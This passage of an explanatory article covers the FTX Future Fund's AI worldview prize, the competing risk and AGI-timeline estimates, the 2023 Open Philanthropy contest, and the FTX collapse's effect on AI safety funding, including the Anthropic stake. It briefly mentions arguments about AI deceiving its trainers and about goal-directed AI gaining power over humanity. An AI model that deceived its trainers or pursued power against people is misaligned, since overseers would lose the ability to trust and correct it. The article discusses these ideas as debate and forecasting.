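A more important discrepancy is between two estimates from the same 42 people. Their answers averaged 23.2% when Bates asked them directly for the overall risk, but he got about 2.3% when he multiplied each person's own six answers and averaged the products in the same way. They apparently gave a risk ten times lower when they had to estimate it in steps. Perhaps they hesitated to call any step nearly certain, or perhaps their overall guesses were careless. It isn't clear from the survey which explanation is right. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, and removing the most extreme ones, as a reader suggested, raised it to about 7%.

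Bates replied that the single number had never been his main point. He asked readers to imagine buying a house with a 10% risk of fire each year, then hearing that a bad electrician had wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% risk and the rest have 1%. A sensible owner would find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. Similarly, he thought funders should try to find out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk.

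The reader who used the coin example agreed that distributions matter, but doubted that Bates's described different kinds of world. It mostly shows how much 42 people disagreed. Suppose a quarter of respondents think making AI safe will be easy and the rest think it hopeless. They may disagree about a fixed fact of nature, or about something safety work could change, such as whether careful companies build advanced AI first. In the second case, the spread of answers is no reason to think safety work is futile.

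### Grace's counterarguments

Bates accepted Carlsmith's steps but disputed the arithmetic. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned the reasoning behind the steps in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". She reduced the usual argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad by human standards, and the systems will be powerful enough to achieve them.

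Grace thought "goal-directed" was too vague a term to support the argument. Businesses will want software that gets things done, but that may not require the relentless pursuit of one outcome that makes AI dangerous. She also thought AI might not end up with bad goals. Image generators draw convincing faces, with no features missing, although nobody defined a face for them, and AI might learn human values about as well. She doubted that intelligence alone brings power, since people came to dominate the Earth largely by sharing knowledge, and they will have capable AI tools of their own. Finally, she argued that the same reasoning would make corporations a threat to humanity's survival. They can do far more than any individual and don't share all of humanity's goals, yet they haven't destroyed it.

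Some of Grace's objections have decent replies. A program that draws typical faces is different from one that searches for the image a face detector scores highest, and that image often looks nothing like a face. Corporations consist of people, so they can't outthink people by much or do without them. But Grace only had to weaken the argument. If Beckstead had halved his confidence in any one of her three claims, his 15% would have fallen to 7.5%, which was still slightly too high for a prize.

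She probably couldn't have won it anyway, because the essay is dated 31 August, more than three weeks before the announcement, although it reached LessWrong and the EA Forum only in October. The criticism contest was open until 1 September, but the essay wasn't among its winners either.

### AGI by 2043

In "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon", the pseudonymous porby put the median date for AGI at around 2030, much earlier than Beckstead did. On Beckstead's curve, the chance of AGI by then was about 7%. porby mainly argued that simple and wasteful designs had already captured a surprising amount of intelligence with little effort, so much more was probably within easy reach, and that hardware also had plenty of room to improve.

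At the other extreme, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" in the contest that replaced the prize in 2023. They multiplied ten probabilities. The first five were for finding the right algorithms (60%), getting AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running it for less than $25 an hour (16%), building cheap and capable robots (60%) and making enough chips and electricity (46%). These multiply to about 1%. The other five, for avoiding serious delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression, lowered the estimate to 0.4%.

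This has the same structure as the Carlsmith model but with more steps, and at each step it is hard to fully assume that all the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, if AI already learned faster than people, investors would invest heavily in chips and AI would help design the robots.

Readers seem to have preferred porby's post to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Porby's has more than 300 karma on LessWrong, while *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), the Forum's index page, lists Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's with 98 karma and 92 comments. The comparison is rough because the sites have different readers. Readers were not simply rewarding alarm, since Grace's less alarmed essay also passed 300 karma on LessWrong.

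### Cancellation and the 2023 contest

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, with about six weeks of the contest left. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement warning that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Ten days after the bankruptcy, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a replacement with less money and different judges. It would accept anything posted since 23 September, so that people's work would not be wasted. In the comments, porby wrote that they had taken a week away from unrelated business because of the prize, and that their post would almost certainly not exist without a financial incentive.

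*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) announced $225,000 in prizes, only slightly more than the Future Fund's guaranteed minimum. The contest dropped the Future Fund's thresholds, and an entry could now win by clarifying a concept or identifying what a disagreement depended on. This partly addressed Sempere's complaint.

There were 135 entries and six winners. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists $25,000 prizes for Bates and for Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI is unlikely to deceive its trainers by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for using comparable events to estimate the risk from AI. Quintin Pope won $50,000 for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's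 abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour.

The other $50,000 went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, for the only winning entry about when AGI would arrive. They argued that people who expect to be very rich or dead soon have less reason to save, so widespread belief in imminent AGI should push up long-term interest rates. Rates were low, so they concluded that investors didn't expect it. Several commenters thought this was obvious and that investors just weren't paying attention. Sanders replied that investors had a lot of money at stake, so their opinion was at least some evidence. Matthew Barnett doubted the mechanism, because people afraid of missing out on an AI boom might save more, which would lower rates.

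All six winners gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later. Chris Leong asked how much they had changed Open Philanthropy's views, and his question received 68 karma, two more than the announcement. Schukraft answered that even the staff who had judged the contest had not collectively moved "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than they were.

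Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament the institute had run from June to October 2022, and called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. The Future Fund's second panel might therefore have been much easier than Beckstead to convince that the risk was low.

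### The forecasts in late 2026

The tournament also asked about shorter-term progress. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters, who were the least worried about extinction, had also underestimated progress by more, although one competition is weak evidence of how well they judged the danger.

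AI has since advanced much faster than Beckstead's curve suggested. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator that does not sell AI models, measured the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now as high as 27 hours for public models. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. OpenAI, which has an interest in such forecasts, said in "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in how companies train their base models as soon as 2027.

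Of the forecasts made for the two contests, porby's looks the best so far. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a model that succeeds half the time can't simply replace an employee. AGI in the Future Fund's sense would have to transform the whole economy, including manual work, and that hasn't happened. Problems with robots, chips or electricity could still delay it past 2030. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast is reasonable only if such obstacles are almost certain to prevent AGI for another sixteen years.

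## The FTX collapse and the money for AI safety

### The run on FTX

Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that was supposed to be separate from the FTX exchange. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a larger exchange, said the company would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and by 8 November it had stopped paying them. The run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

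The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They could no longer process grants, and they expected the fund to break many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

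### What the Forum asked

The resignation post received 680 karma, and much of the discussion under it was about what the movement's leaders had known. Kerry Vaughan, relaying accounts from friends, wrote that many of Alameda's staff had left together in 2018 after complaining of reckless trading and poor financial controls. Vaughan believed that this was widely known among leaders, including some of the Future Fund's team, but did not claim that they knew of any fraud.

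People who had left Alameda at the time disagreed about the details. One said there was "no elaborate conspiracy" and that anyone who had heard Bankman-Fried on a podcast knew about his appetite for risk. Another, whom Vaughan had quoted, thought his appetite for risk mattered less than his contempt for legal safeguards. This person warned that details could be wrong, but recalled that Alameda had made perhaps $10–30 million by exploiting a gap in Japanese prices and then lost nearly all of it, including a couple of million in transfers that nobody noticed had failed to arrive.

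The same person remembered telling at least a handful of people in 2018 that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but thought they had probably taken it as hyperbole. Yudkowsky said he had asked around among leaders in 2021 and heard only that Alameda had been through a hard breakup. But almost everyone Habryka talked to told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. His sources seemed afraid of retribution and insisted on confidentiality.

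Several commenters wanted the names of the leaders who had received warnings. One reader asked how those leaders could then have promoted Bankman-Fried as a model of the movement's values. Habryka guessed that the people who heard the warnings and those who promoted him were mostly in different parts of the movement. The former employee thought leaders hadn't taken the warnings seriously.

Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA and 80,000 Hours, later commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Many people on the Forum were asking a broader question, which was whether EA leaders should have considered Sam Bankman-Fried too unreliable to build a movement around, even if they didn't suspect a crime.

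### Promised, committed, paid and returned

Estimates of how much money AI safety lost can easily be too high, because people use the fund's plans, its grant announcements and its actual payments interchangeably. The planned amounts were the largest of the three, but the fund never promised a particular share to AI. The fund hoped to distribute $100 million to $1 billion a year, so if AI had kept its 15% share, it would have received $15 million to $150 million a year.

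The fund committed much less. It had reported $20 million in AI grants by mid-June, and its commitments to all causes reached about $160 million by September. It paid out even less than it committed. The team expected many grants to go unpaid, and some recipients returned money they had already received.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, received a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation in 2022. After the collapse, ARC said the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return all of it. A list of grants would still count the $1.25 million as AI safety funding, even though ARC planned to keep none of it.

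### Emergency money

On the day the Future Fund team resigned, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI, while it worked out how much the remaining money now had to cover. It soon invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants. Pausing made sense because Open Philanthropy would need to compare these projects with the ones it was already planning to support.

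The pause ended in January 2023, but Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for longtermist grants, one that a large share of its grants from the previous eighteen months would not have met. Another reason for the higher bar, besides FTX, was that shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of much of Moskovitz's fortune, lost about 64% of their value during 2022. Longtermist projects would probably have faced a tighter budget even if FTX had survived.

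Smaller funders tried to help people through the first weeks after the collapse. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, offered Future Fund grantees bridging grants of less than $10,000, with an application that took under ten minutes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, promoted a faster route to its grants. This help could cover someone's rent for a few months but could not replace a grant of several million dollars.

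Large organisations had better options. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco that had received $6.5 million from FTX. Individuals and new projects with small grants were probably in the worst position. Most of the fund's AI grants had come from regrantors, whose job was to find projects that larger funders would miss.

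### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already received their money had a different problem. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what it can for creditors, and American law lets it recover some payments from before the bankruptcy. This is known as a clawback. How far back it can reach depends on the type of payment:

- 90 days for most payments that favoured one creditor over others
- two years for fraudulent transfers under federal law
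- often four years for fraudulent transfers under state law

A payment can be a "fraudulent transfer" even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The term covers payments a company made to cheat its creditors, and those it made while insolvent without getting reasonably equivalent value in return. A donation easily fits the second description, because the donor gets little or nothing back.

Someone who sold FTX computers at a fair price, suspecting nothing, could keep the payment because FTX had received something of equal value. A charity that suspected nothing generally could not keep a gift on those grounds, because it had given nothing of equal value in return. In 1998 Congress protected many ordinary donations by individuals, but not those meant to defraud creditors.

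The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year window. Both sides had reasons to settle, because fighting the estate in court could cost a small charity more than its grant, and the estate had to pay lawyers to pursue money that grantees might have spent. The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so some grantees did not know for a long time whether they would keep their money.

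| Recipient | Received from FTX | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Said it intended to return everything |
| CAIS | $6.5 million | Declined to account for the money voluntarily, so the estate asked the court in 2023 for power to demand records |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $5 million | The estate sued, and Lightcone later settled |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Agreed in December 2023 to pay back an equal amount |

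Habryka leads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. In the days after the collapse, he was seriously considering giving back much of Lightcone's FTX money. He wanted a way to help the customers directly rather than send the money to FTX, which someone was apparently hacking at the time. He also thought clawbacks were unlikely, but he turned out to be wrong in Lightcone's case.

Effective Ventures repaid the most. The sum was larger than all the AI grants the Future Fund had reported by June combined, although much of it had paid for work on other causes. The settlement equalled everything Effective Ventures had received from FTX that year, so the organisation had to replace whatever it had already spent. It also decided to split CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects into separate organisations.

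### Did the collapse set AI safety back?

The FTX collapse hurt the people who lost grants, some of whom had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised funding. AI safety also lost its fastest large funder, and the remaining funders spent months on legal questions and emergency applications. The scandal damaged the reputation of the effective altruism movement, which had trained or funded many of the people working on AI safety.

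The effect on total funding is much harder to measure. Nobody keeps an official count, and one large grant can distort a year's total. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's policy centre nearly $39 million in 2021 to spend over three years. In an overview of AI safety funding posted on LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. If the Future Fund had continued, it could have added $15–150 million a year for AI, which is between about a third of that amount and more than three times it.

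AI safety does not appear to have shrunk in the years after the collapse. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work related to AI. McAleese counted about 400 people working on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. These counts are rough, and some of the increase may come from including people who were missed in 2022, but that probably doesn't explain an increase this large.

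OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Within a year the British government had committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute, and politicians were discussing the risk of human extinction from AI. This was bound to attract people and money to AI safety whatever had happened to FTX. So the growth after 2022 doesn't show that the collapse was harmless, because the public's sudden interest in AI may have outweighed the damage.

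The effect of the collapse also depends on the comparison. If FTX had been honest and rich, AI safety would probably have had more funding, but this was never possible because Bankman-Fried had been taking customers' money. If FTX had never given anything, the field would have gone without some useful grants but avoided the broken promises, legal bills and scandal. It isn't clear that FTX's giving left AI safety better off, and it probably didn't leave grantees that returned everything better off.

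### Dependence on one donor

Critics thought the movement could have avoided much of the harm. It knew that Bankman-Fried took enormous risks, and MacAskill had mentioned six months earlier that FTX might crash. Grantees could have kept larger reserves or delayed hiring until the money arrived. Leaders could have accepted his donations without making him the public face of the movement.

The defence of taking Bankman-Fried's money is that no safer donor of his size was available. Venture capital firms with far more experience vetting companies had invested in FTX at a valuation of up to $32 billion. Turning down the Future Fund would also have left AI safety more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In early 2022 the fund seemed to diversify the field's funding, but its failure left that funding more concentrated.

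Habryka distrusted Bankman-Fried but accepted FTX's money, partly because he reasoned that every dollar Lightcone took from FTX left better funders with more to spend elsewhere. He also expected the money to come with more independence. He was more careful about long commitments, and chose a different lender when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property. He later thought his mistake had been to stay quiet about his concerns, and admitted that the grant had made him more hesitant to speak.

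Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that grantees should state their reservations publicly when they accept a grant. If the funder kept paying, everyone would know that criticism was safe. Another commenter doubted that many funders would tolerate this. Bensinger answered that the institute had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder, and he didn't think it had lost money as a result.

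That is encouraging, but the institute was well known and Open Philanthropy was unusually tolerant, so a less established grantee takes a bigger risk. When readers in the same thread asked what should happen to leaders who had been negligent, Ozzie Gooen replied that he was several layers deep in funding structures that began with those people. He compared this to being asked to write publicly about what he loved and hated about his boss.

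The claim that nobody could have found another donor like Bankman-Fried seems right, but that doesn't excuse how the movement used his money. Even with a single donor, the movement could have kept reserves, publicised him less and passed on warnings, all without predicting the fraud.

### The Anthropic stake

Bankman-Fried's largest bet on AI was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff who were worried about the technology's dangers. Grigera Naón dates the investment to late 2021, and Anthropic announced the funding round in April 2022. He got about 13.5% of the company, which then had around 40 employees, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026).

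The investment in Anthropic was 25 times what the Future Fund had granted for AI by June 2022. Whether it counts as money for AI safety depends on one's view of Anthropic, which does safety research but also competes to build the most powerful models. The company kept the cash, and the FTX estate recovered its money by selling the shares to other investors.

The FTX estate sold 44.5 million Anthropic shares in two lots in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, or $30 each. The buyers included the Ford Foundation, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked. Grigera Naón valued the same stake at about $35 billion shortly before Anthropic went public in November 2026, when the company expected to sell shares for $70 to $78. If that valuation used the top of the range, the stake was worth about $39 billion at the closing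 price of $87.64 on 23 November.

Bankman-Fried has complained about the sale, but the estate's job was to repay customers. Selling brought in nearly three times the original investment and ended the risk of holding a stake in a young company. The customers whose money he had misused would have had a better claim to any profits than his favourite causes, so it would be strange to count the missing $38 billion as a loss to AI safety.

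Anthropic's staff and founders may now have far more to give than he did. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) divides the company's charitable commitments into three parts. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion at $95 each, and the company will match each share they give with up to three more, worth an estimated $53 billion in total. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but they can change their minds.

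Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety. Even 1% of the employees' own pledges would be about $210 million at the price on 23 November, more than four times McAleese's estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2023. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will put them in donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for paying charities.

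Charities are preparing for the money without counting on it. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of a wild animal charity said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the organization might grow a lot but did not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". Its founders also invested early in Anthropic and have moved that stake into a nonprofit.

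About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, so thousands of people will decide where the money goes. That should make it harder for one person's bad judgment or misconduct to ruin the field's plans. Anthropic is also a listed company with audited accounts, and once a charity sells donated shares, it no longer depends on their price. Until the shares are sold, though, all the donors hold the same stock. Each $1 fall in the share price cuts the combined value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the matches by about $1.6 billion.

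The new donors also have a financial interest in a company that AI safety groups may need to criticise. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI and have backing from the company's allies. A charity could reduce this problem by finding donors outside the AI industry, but few of them are likely to have as much to give.
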